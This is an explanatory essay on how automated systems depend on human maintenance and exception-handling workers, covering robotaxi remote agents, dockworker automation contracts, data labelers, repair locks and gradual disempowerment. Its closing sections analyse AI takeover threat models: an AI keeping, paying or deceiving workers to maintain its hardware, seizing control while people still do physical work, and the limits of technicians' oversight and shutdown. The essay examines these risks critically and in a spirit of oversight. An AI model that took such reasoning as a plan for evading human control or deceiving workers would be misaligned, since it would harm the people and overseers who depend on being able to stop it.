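| Safe stopping | Clearer roads while cars waited | Fewer passengers stuck in traffic lanes | Computers that could start without the faulty file |
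| Spares | Little effect | Little effect | Useful only if they ran different software |
| Manual fallback | People could drive cars away | People could drive cars away | Too slow for a large airline |
| Gradual updates | No effect | Unknown, because Baidu has not published the cause | Far fewer crashes |

Reserve staff are expensive if they do nothing else. Keeping 100 extra agents on duty around the clock would take about 420 employees. A cheaper option is to train staff with other jobs to answer simple requests when needed. Waymo told the regulator that it has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists it can call on.

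Cities already supply backup labor without being paid for it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a March 2026 hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo, as Gioino reports. City agencies want the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises that become more demanding as a company's fleet grows. The law professor Matthew Wansley has proposed that regulators require simulations of emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Such tests would also show how many staff a company has available. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had given Senator Markey worldwide numbers two weeks earlier.

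A company can also reduce the number of requests. Waymo now gets an automatic alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. If this removed 90% of the requests, it would relieve the queue as much as having ten times as many agents. But more cars would cross dark intersections without a human check, though that check is imperfect, as the Austin school bus case showed.

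A car that stops in a safe place gives people more time to respond. At the curb it can wait an hour for help, while in a traffic lane it may hold up an ambulance within minutes. The engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation treats a car as level 4 if it can reach a safe state without a person. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. In June 2026, Chinese officials completed a draft of a mandatory national standard that would require cars to cope using their own systems when remote help fails. Stopping safely is hard on an elevated road with no shoulder, or when hundreds of cars need parking at once.

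Spare machines and parts are most useful when the shared cause is a hardware defect. Suppose 300 robots in the earlier 1,000-robot fleet fail in one week because their bearings came from the same faulty batch. The repairs take 600 hours, on top of the usual 40 hours a day. Six technicians on duty provide 48 hours a day, which leaves 8 for the backlog, so catching up takes 75 days. Sixty spare robots would replace only a fifth of the failed ones, and the stock of bearings would probably run out before the repairs were finished. Buying parts from two suppliers would make such a defect less likely to affect the whole fleet.

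Manual fallback requires equipment that people can operate and people who still know how to operate it. Firefighters could move Waymo's cars because the cars have steering wheels. Goodall expects that some future vehicles won't have them, and a crew would have to tow those vehicles. Delta's experience suggests that manual fallback also has limited capacity. Staff may be able to assign crews to 50 flights by hand, but probably not to several thousand, so an operator needs to decide in advance which part of the service to keep running.

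Gradual updates limit how many machines a single mistake can affect. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small group of computers first and watches for crashes before sending them to larger groups. If the faulty file had gone to only 1% of the affected computers, technicians would have had 85,000 to repair instead of 8.5 million. The delay leaves the remaining computers without the newest protection, so a security company must keep it short. Operators of robots and cars can usually wait longer between groups, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault.

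## Who gains control from the dependence on human workers

An operator that relies on technicians, remote agents or outside vendors gives them some control over its automated systems, meaning the practical ability to stop a system, correct what it does, or withhold something it needs. Four parties can have this control, and the table shows how each might use it with a robotaxi fleet.

| Holder | Stop | Correct | Withhold |
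|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suspends rides | Updates the software | Money for staff and cars |
| Support workers | Strike | Free a stuck car or repair a faulty one | Labor |
| Vendor, or the country where support staff work | Shuts off software or a network link | Changes the software or the rules for staff | Parts, updates, permission to work |
| Society, through regulators, courts and customers | Suspends permits | Demands a recall | Permits and fares |

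The operator normally has the most control, because it chooses the machines and pays the staff. It loses some whenever it can't quickly replace a group of workers or a supplier.

### How dockworkers bargained over robots

Ports have the longest record of workers bargaining over automation. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers on the US West Coast, and the Pacific Maritime Association represents their employers. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022), a study written for the employers, reports that the union accepted labor-saving machinery in 1960 and fully robotic terminals in 2008.

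In return for the 2008 concession, the union gained jurisdiction over the maintenance and repair of all present and future cargo-handling equipment, so employers must give this work to its members. The clause, which the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) quoted in a letter to the Port of Los Angeles, describes repair work as the "functional equivalent" of the jobs that robots will replace. The arbitrator who settles disputes between the two sides called the new repair work "a huge gain for the Union".

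The union's jurisdiction over repair work has gaps. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (2008) includes a section on exceptions and a definition of warranty work, which vendors often do on new machines. The mechanics' agreement for Los Angeles and Long Beach, published by the Pacific Maritime Association (2022), also lets employers contract work to outside repair firms. The conditions attached to these clauses determine how much repair work the union actually controls.

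*Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (UCLA Labor Center, 2024) describes protections added in the dockworkers' contract for 2022 to 2028. Automated terminals must employ a minimum number of people, including "automation clerks" who monitor the machines and resolve exceptions. The tentative version also fixed the number of mechanics, according to S&P Global. Remote crane operators must work on the dock. Without that rule, employers could have moved the job to a cheaper country, as Waymo did with about half of its remote agents.

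The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that the 45,000 strikers won a 62% pay increase over six years, and that the union and employers reached a deal on automation in January 2025. According to the ILA (2025), nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which lasts until September 30, 2030.

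The East Coast contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction" (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). This restricts employers very little, because the ban would presumably allow a terminal with a single remote operator. The more important rule requires employers to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116, so the rule would create about 152 jobs there. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance. Even with the added job, a semi-automated crane needs less labor than a conventional one.

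Both unions succeeded because they could already close the ports, not because technicians were important. They used that power to claim work on machines that were still rare. The ILWU won its repair clause six years before the first automated terminal opened in Los Angeles. Warehouse workers without a strong union are in a worse position, because employers can install the robots first and decide later who will repair them.

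The unions' power also has limits. In 2002, a labor dispute shut the West Coast ports for 11 days, until President George W. Bush obtained a court order to reopen them. Timing can help the workers, though, and the current West Coast contract expires on July 1, 2028, two weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics begin (Journal of Commerce, 2026). Unions have also tried legislation, but in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have stopped automated port equipment from using the state's power grid.

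### Two studies of the same terminals

Employers and the ILWU each paid for a study of the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and the studies seem to contradict each other. Nacht and Henry found that paid hours there rose 31.5% from 2015 to 2021, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. They concluded that automation had increased the demand for dockworkers. Flaming and Burns (2022), in *Someone Else's Ocean*, estimated that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021.

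Both findings can be true. Nacht and Henry also report that container traffic at the automated terminals more than doubled. If traffic doubled and hours rose by 31.5%, each container needed about 34% less labor. UCLA's researchers explain that most of the extra containers came from conventional terminals, where they would have provided more work. The employers' study counts the hours those containers added at the automated terminals, while the union's study estimates the hours they would have needed without automation.

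The union's comparison is a better measure of automation's effect, because moving cargo between neighboring terminals doesn't create demand for labor. Its weakness is that some cargo might have gone to other ports if Los Angeles and Long Beach hadn't automated. The employers' starting point is also questionable. Nacht and Henry treat 2015 as the last year before automation, but UCLA dates the first automated equipment to 2014.

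The hours Nacht and Henry counted exclude mechanics' work, so their study can't show how much repair work the machines created. One labor representative told UCLA's researchers that the promise of mechanics' jobs was "empty", because very few dockworkers had successfully retrained. A terminal operator pointed out that technicians might repair some faults remotely by correcting the software. That would make a mechanic on the dock less necessary unless the union's jurisdiction covered remote work too.

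No union dockworker was laid off in the two years Flaming and Burns studied, according to LAist, because the contract guarantees base wages. The guarantee covers up to 40 hours a week until retirement, but only for registered workers. The ports also have more than 10,000 "casuals", who take shifts when there is enough work and hope to register. They have no vote in the union, and a fall in hours probably affects them first. The union's leverage therefore protects its current members better than the people waiting to join.

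### Why technicians have more leverage than data workers

Workers' leverage depends on how much their absence costs the operator each day and how long it takes to replace them. Suppose 20 technicians stop work, which costs a warehouse $50,000 a day, and replacing them takes 60 days. The operator loses $3 million, or $150,000 per technician, so it has good reason to offer a raise. If 1,000 labelers stop work, which costs a company $2,000 a day, and replacing them takes five days, the company loses $10 per labeler.

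The table gives rough estimates of both delays for several groups.

| Group | Absence shows | Replacing them takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse floor responders | Within a shift | Days |
| Robot technicians | Within days or weeks | Months to years |
| Robotaxi remote agents | Within minutes or hours | Weeks |
| Experts who write test problems for AI | After months | Weeks |
| Routine data labelers | After months | Hours to days |

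Technicians' leverage takes time to build. In the hypothetical warehouse described earlier, 87% of the robots would still work after a week without repairs, so a short strike might achieve little. Floor responders could stop the warehouse much sooner, but the operator could train office staff to pick up fallen items. A strike by both groups would be far more effective than one by either alone.

Many data workers work alone at home, in different countries, for a platform that can send their tasks elsewhere. Most don't know which company will use the data, so they can't easily put pressure on it. Their low pay also makes it hard to go without work for even a few days.

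Their attempts to organize have mostly run into these problems. In May 2023, more than 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated content or labeled data for services such as Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Earlier that year, a contractor had closed its Facebook moderation operation there and dismissed about 260 people. Many of them sued, and in 2024 a Kenyan appeals court ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, could face trial in the country. The case gave them more influence than a strike could have, because the work had already moved elsewhere.

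In March 2024, Scale AI's labeling platform Remotasks cut off its workers in Kenya with little notice. It could leave easily because it had no plant to close or machinery to move. In the United States, more than 200 contractors who rated Google's AI products lost their jobs in 2025 during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some had been trying to organize, and they alleged retaliation.

People whose work becomes training data have done better when they also do something a company needs immediately. Hollywood writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, though the contract left open whether studios could train models on their scripts. A dockworker complained to UCLA about software that learns from crane operators' movements: "I don't think I gave you permission to steal my skill". Crane operators could raise this in contract talks because the port still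 needs them to move containers, whereas labelers who only produce data have no other work to withhold.

### Repair locks, service contracts and staff abroad

A company that buys a machine may still need the vendor's permission to repair it. Vendors can reserve diagnostic software for their own technicians, refuse to sell parts, or program a machine to reject parts they haven't approved. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere in January 2025, alleging that it gave full repair software only to its dealers. In 2023, security researchers in Poland reported that some trains made by the manufacturer Newag wouldn't start after a stay at a competitor's workshop, because of instructions in their software. Newag denied responsibility.

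A repair lock gives a vendor power over prices even if it never stops a machine. Agility's humanoid robot Digit, for example, costs about $220,000 with setup, plus $36,000 a year for support. If the robot lasts five years, buying a similar one from a competitor would cost $44,000 a year, plus the same for support. Without a contractual limit, Agility could therefore raise its support fee to almost $80,000 a year before switching became cheaper. Walmart's contracts with Symbotic cover support and spare parts in advance, which may protect Walmart from such increases. Walmart's stake in Symbotic also gives it some influence.

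Governments can use service staff to influence foreign factories. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and American equipment suppliers withdrew their staff from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. This left YMTC without the people who best knew how to maintain its machines. Withdrawing staff takes longer to affect a factory than cutting off its power, and it encourages the other country to train its own technicians.

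US officials have similar worries about Chinese equipment. About 80% of the large cranes that unload ships at US ports come from the Chinese company ZPMC. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that ZPMC had pressed for remote access to some of them. Remote access would help the company diagnose faults, but it could also let someone in China disable a crane. ZPMC denied that its cranes were a security threat. A port could reduce the risk by opening the connection only during a repair and recording what the vendor does.

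Countries where remote staff work could also gain influence. If Waymo's 70 remote agents were busy 83% of the time, as estimated earlier, they would have enough work for 58 people. The 35 agents in the United States couldn't keep up if the Philippines restricted the work or lost its internet connection. The Philippine government would have only brief leverage, though, because Waymo could reduce its service for a few weeks while it trained Americans. If it restricted the work, the Philippines would also lose jobs and discourage other companies from hiring there.

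### When institutions no longer need workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about leverage from single companies to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have needed human labor and thought to function. They think the second reason may matter more.

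A government needs workers to run the economy, taxpayers to provide revenue, and soldiers and police willing to follow orders. That gives it a reason to educate people and limits how badly it can treat them. If AI systems did most of the work and enforced the law, and most tax revenue came from their owners' profits, the government would have less reason to respond to citizens. Elections might continue while officials depended more on AI for advice and administration.

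Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labor receives about 60% of GDP. People mostly earn the money they spend by working, so a large fall in wages would reduce their influence over what companies produce. Governments could tax AI profits and distribute the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen without any AI seeking power, because companies and governments would have competitive reasons to replace people.

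Their main historical evidence is the "rentier state", a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs less from its citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of important groups without giving the public much say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet their votes help them secure large pensions. Both examples suggest that strong political rights can outlast a state's economic dependence on the people who hold them, at least while most other citizens are still working.

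Oil states also show that a government may remain vulnerable to a small group of essential workers. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers nearly stopped exports and helped bring down the shah. If a highly automated economy still needed technicians, they might have similar power. Whether that protected everyone else would depend on whose side the technicians took. Gulf monarchies reduce the risk of such strikes by relying heavily on foreign workers, who can't vote and can be sent home.

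Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate resistance. People form movements in response to what they expect a technology to do, so they may act well before it takes their jobs. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as well as recent strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, so their example supports the prediction of conflict better than a prediction that workers will win.

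Jedlička also expects the AI industry's employees and suppliers to form a bloc that defends it. Well-paid technicians could easily belong to that bloc. Their position would be strongest during the transition, when they were in short supply. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. Workers would have to use their leverage to secure any political rights before wages collapse.

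### Whether AI would need to keep people

Some writers see human upkeep as a safeguard against AI itself. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems would commit "mass suicide" if they exterminated humanity. A post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, makes the argument in more detail. It has four premises:

- The AI has long-term goals, so it needs to keep running.
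- Its hardware needs electricity, repairs and replacement chips, which people provide.
- It can't be sure of doing all this work itself without trying it first.
- People would notice such trials more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its intentions.

If all four are true, an AI pursuing its goals would have reason not to kill everyone suddenly. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, after which the AI would need chip engineers' unwritten knowledge to replace it.

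The first premise may be false. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might not care about its own survival, though an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. A reader of the post objected that an AI would look for partial solutions, such as using fewer computers. If servers failed at the 2% to 5% a month that IBM experienced, 1% of them would still work after about 7.5 to 19 years. Aging would shorten that period, and the power supply would probably fail much sooner. But an AI that needed little hardware and could keep a small power plant running would have years to learn how to make chips.

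Machines' dependence on human workers can also end, though researchers' estimates of when machines could maintain themselves differ by decades. Companies would end it for commercial reasons, whatever an AI's goals were. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. There may be a period when nobody is sure whether the remaining workers are replaceable. An AI that wrongly treated them as replaceable could destroy itself along with everyone else.

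Even while the dependence lasts, it protects only the people whom the AI needs. Fifty million workers, a number within the range Lee suggested in a debate with Cotra, are about 0.6% of the world's population. Including their families and the farmers who feed them would raise the figure, but the dependence would still give an AI little reason to care about most of humanity.

An AI could get the necessary work done by paying people or deceiving them. A technician who replaces a server rarely knows what the server computes. AI Impacts responds that persuading everyone in the chip supply chain would be much harder than persuading a small group. That is true if the workers have to know about the plan, but they don't need to be persuaded if they only have to keep doing their normal jobs.

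Being needed doesn't put people in charge. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, who could have ruined a plantation by collectively refusing to work, but the owners punished anyone who tried. A reader of *The AI Apocalypse Myth* made the same point about farm animals, which people need and keep in enormous numbers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did important physical work. Lee hopes people wouldn't accept such an arrangement.

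The dependence still gives people time and warning. Chip factories, mines and power plants are hard to hide, so people could watch for machines taking over the last human jobs there. They would have to decide beforehand how to respond, because the companies would probably present the change as an ordinary cost saving.

### Repairing a system and overseeing it

A technician with access to a data center can switch off servers, but needs to know when to do so. Google's HardwareDx software already directs technicians by showing them a faulty component and a repair instruction, but they can't tell from this information whether the AI running on the machine is doing something dangerous.

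Engineers design large AI systems, such as Meta's training clusters, to keep running when servers fail, so one technician may not be able to stop them by switching off a single machine.

People who handle exceptions are somewhat closer to overseeing a system, because they see a decision and can change it. But they usually see one decision at a time, not the pattern across thousands. They can also be wrong, as a remote agent was when answering a Waymo car's query about a school bus in Austin. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely.

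Supervising a machine that usually works is difficult. Crane operators told an interviewee in the UCLA study that they struggled to concentrate when the machine did most of the job and they had to step in only occasionally. But people on site notice some things that software misses. Another interviewee described a battery fire in a driverless vehicle at a Long Beach terminal and thought routine human oversight would probably have prevented it. Technicians may therefore be good at spotting smoke, leaks and strange noises but have no way to tell that a model is deceiving its developers.

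Operators have reasons not to let every technician stop the system. If 10,000 technicians each made one mistaken shutdown a year, there would be about 27 mistaken shutdowns a day. An operator could reduce these by requiring two people to agree, or by giving technicians a list of warning signs and a safety team to call. The team would need to know what the AI was doing and have the authority to stop it without asking the managers who profit from it.

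The current West Coast port contract has a rule of this kind, though it protects jobs and doesn't concern dangerous AI. If an independent arbitrator finds that automation has violated dockworkers' rights, the employer may not continue automating until it fixes the violation. A mechanic doesn't have to decide alone whether the problem is serious enough, and the employer can't overrule the arbitrator.
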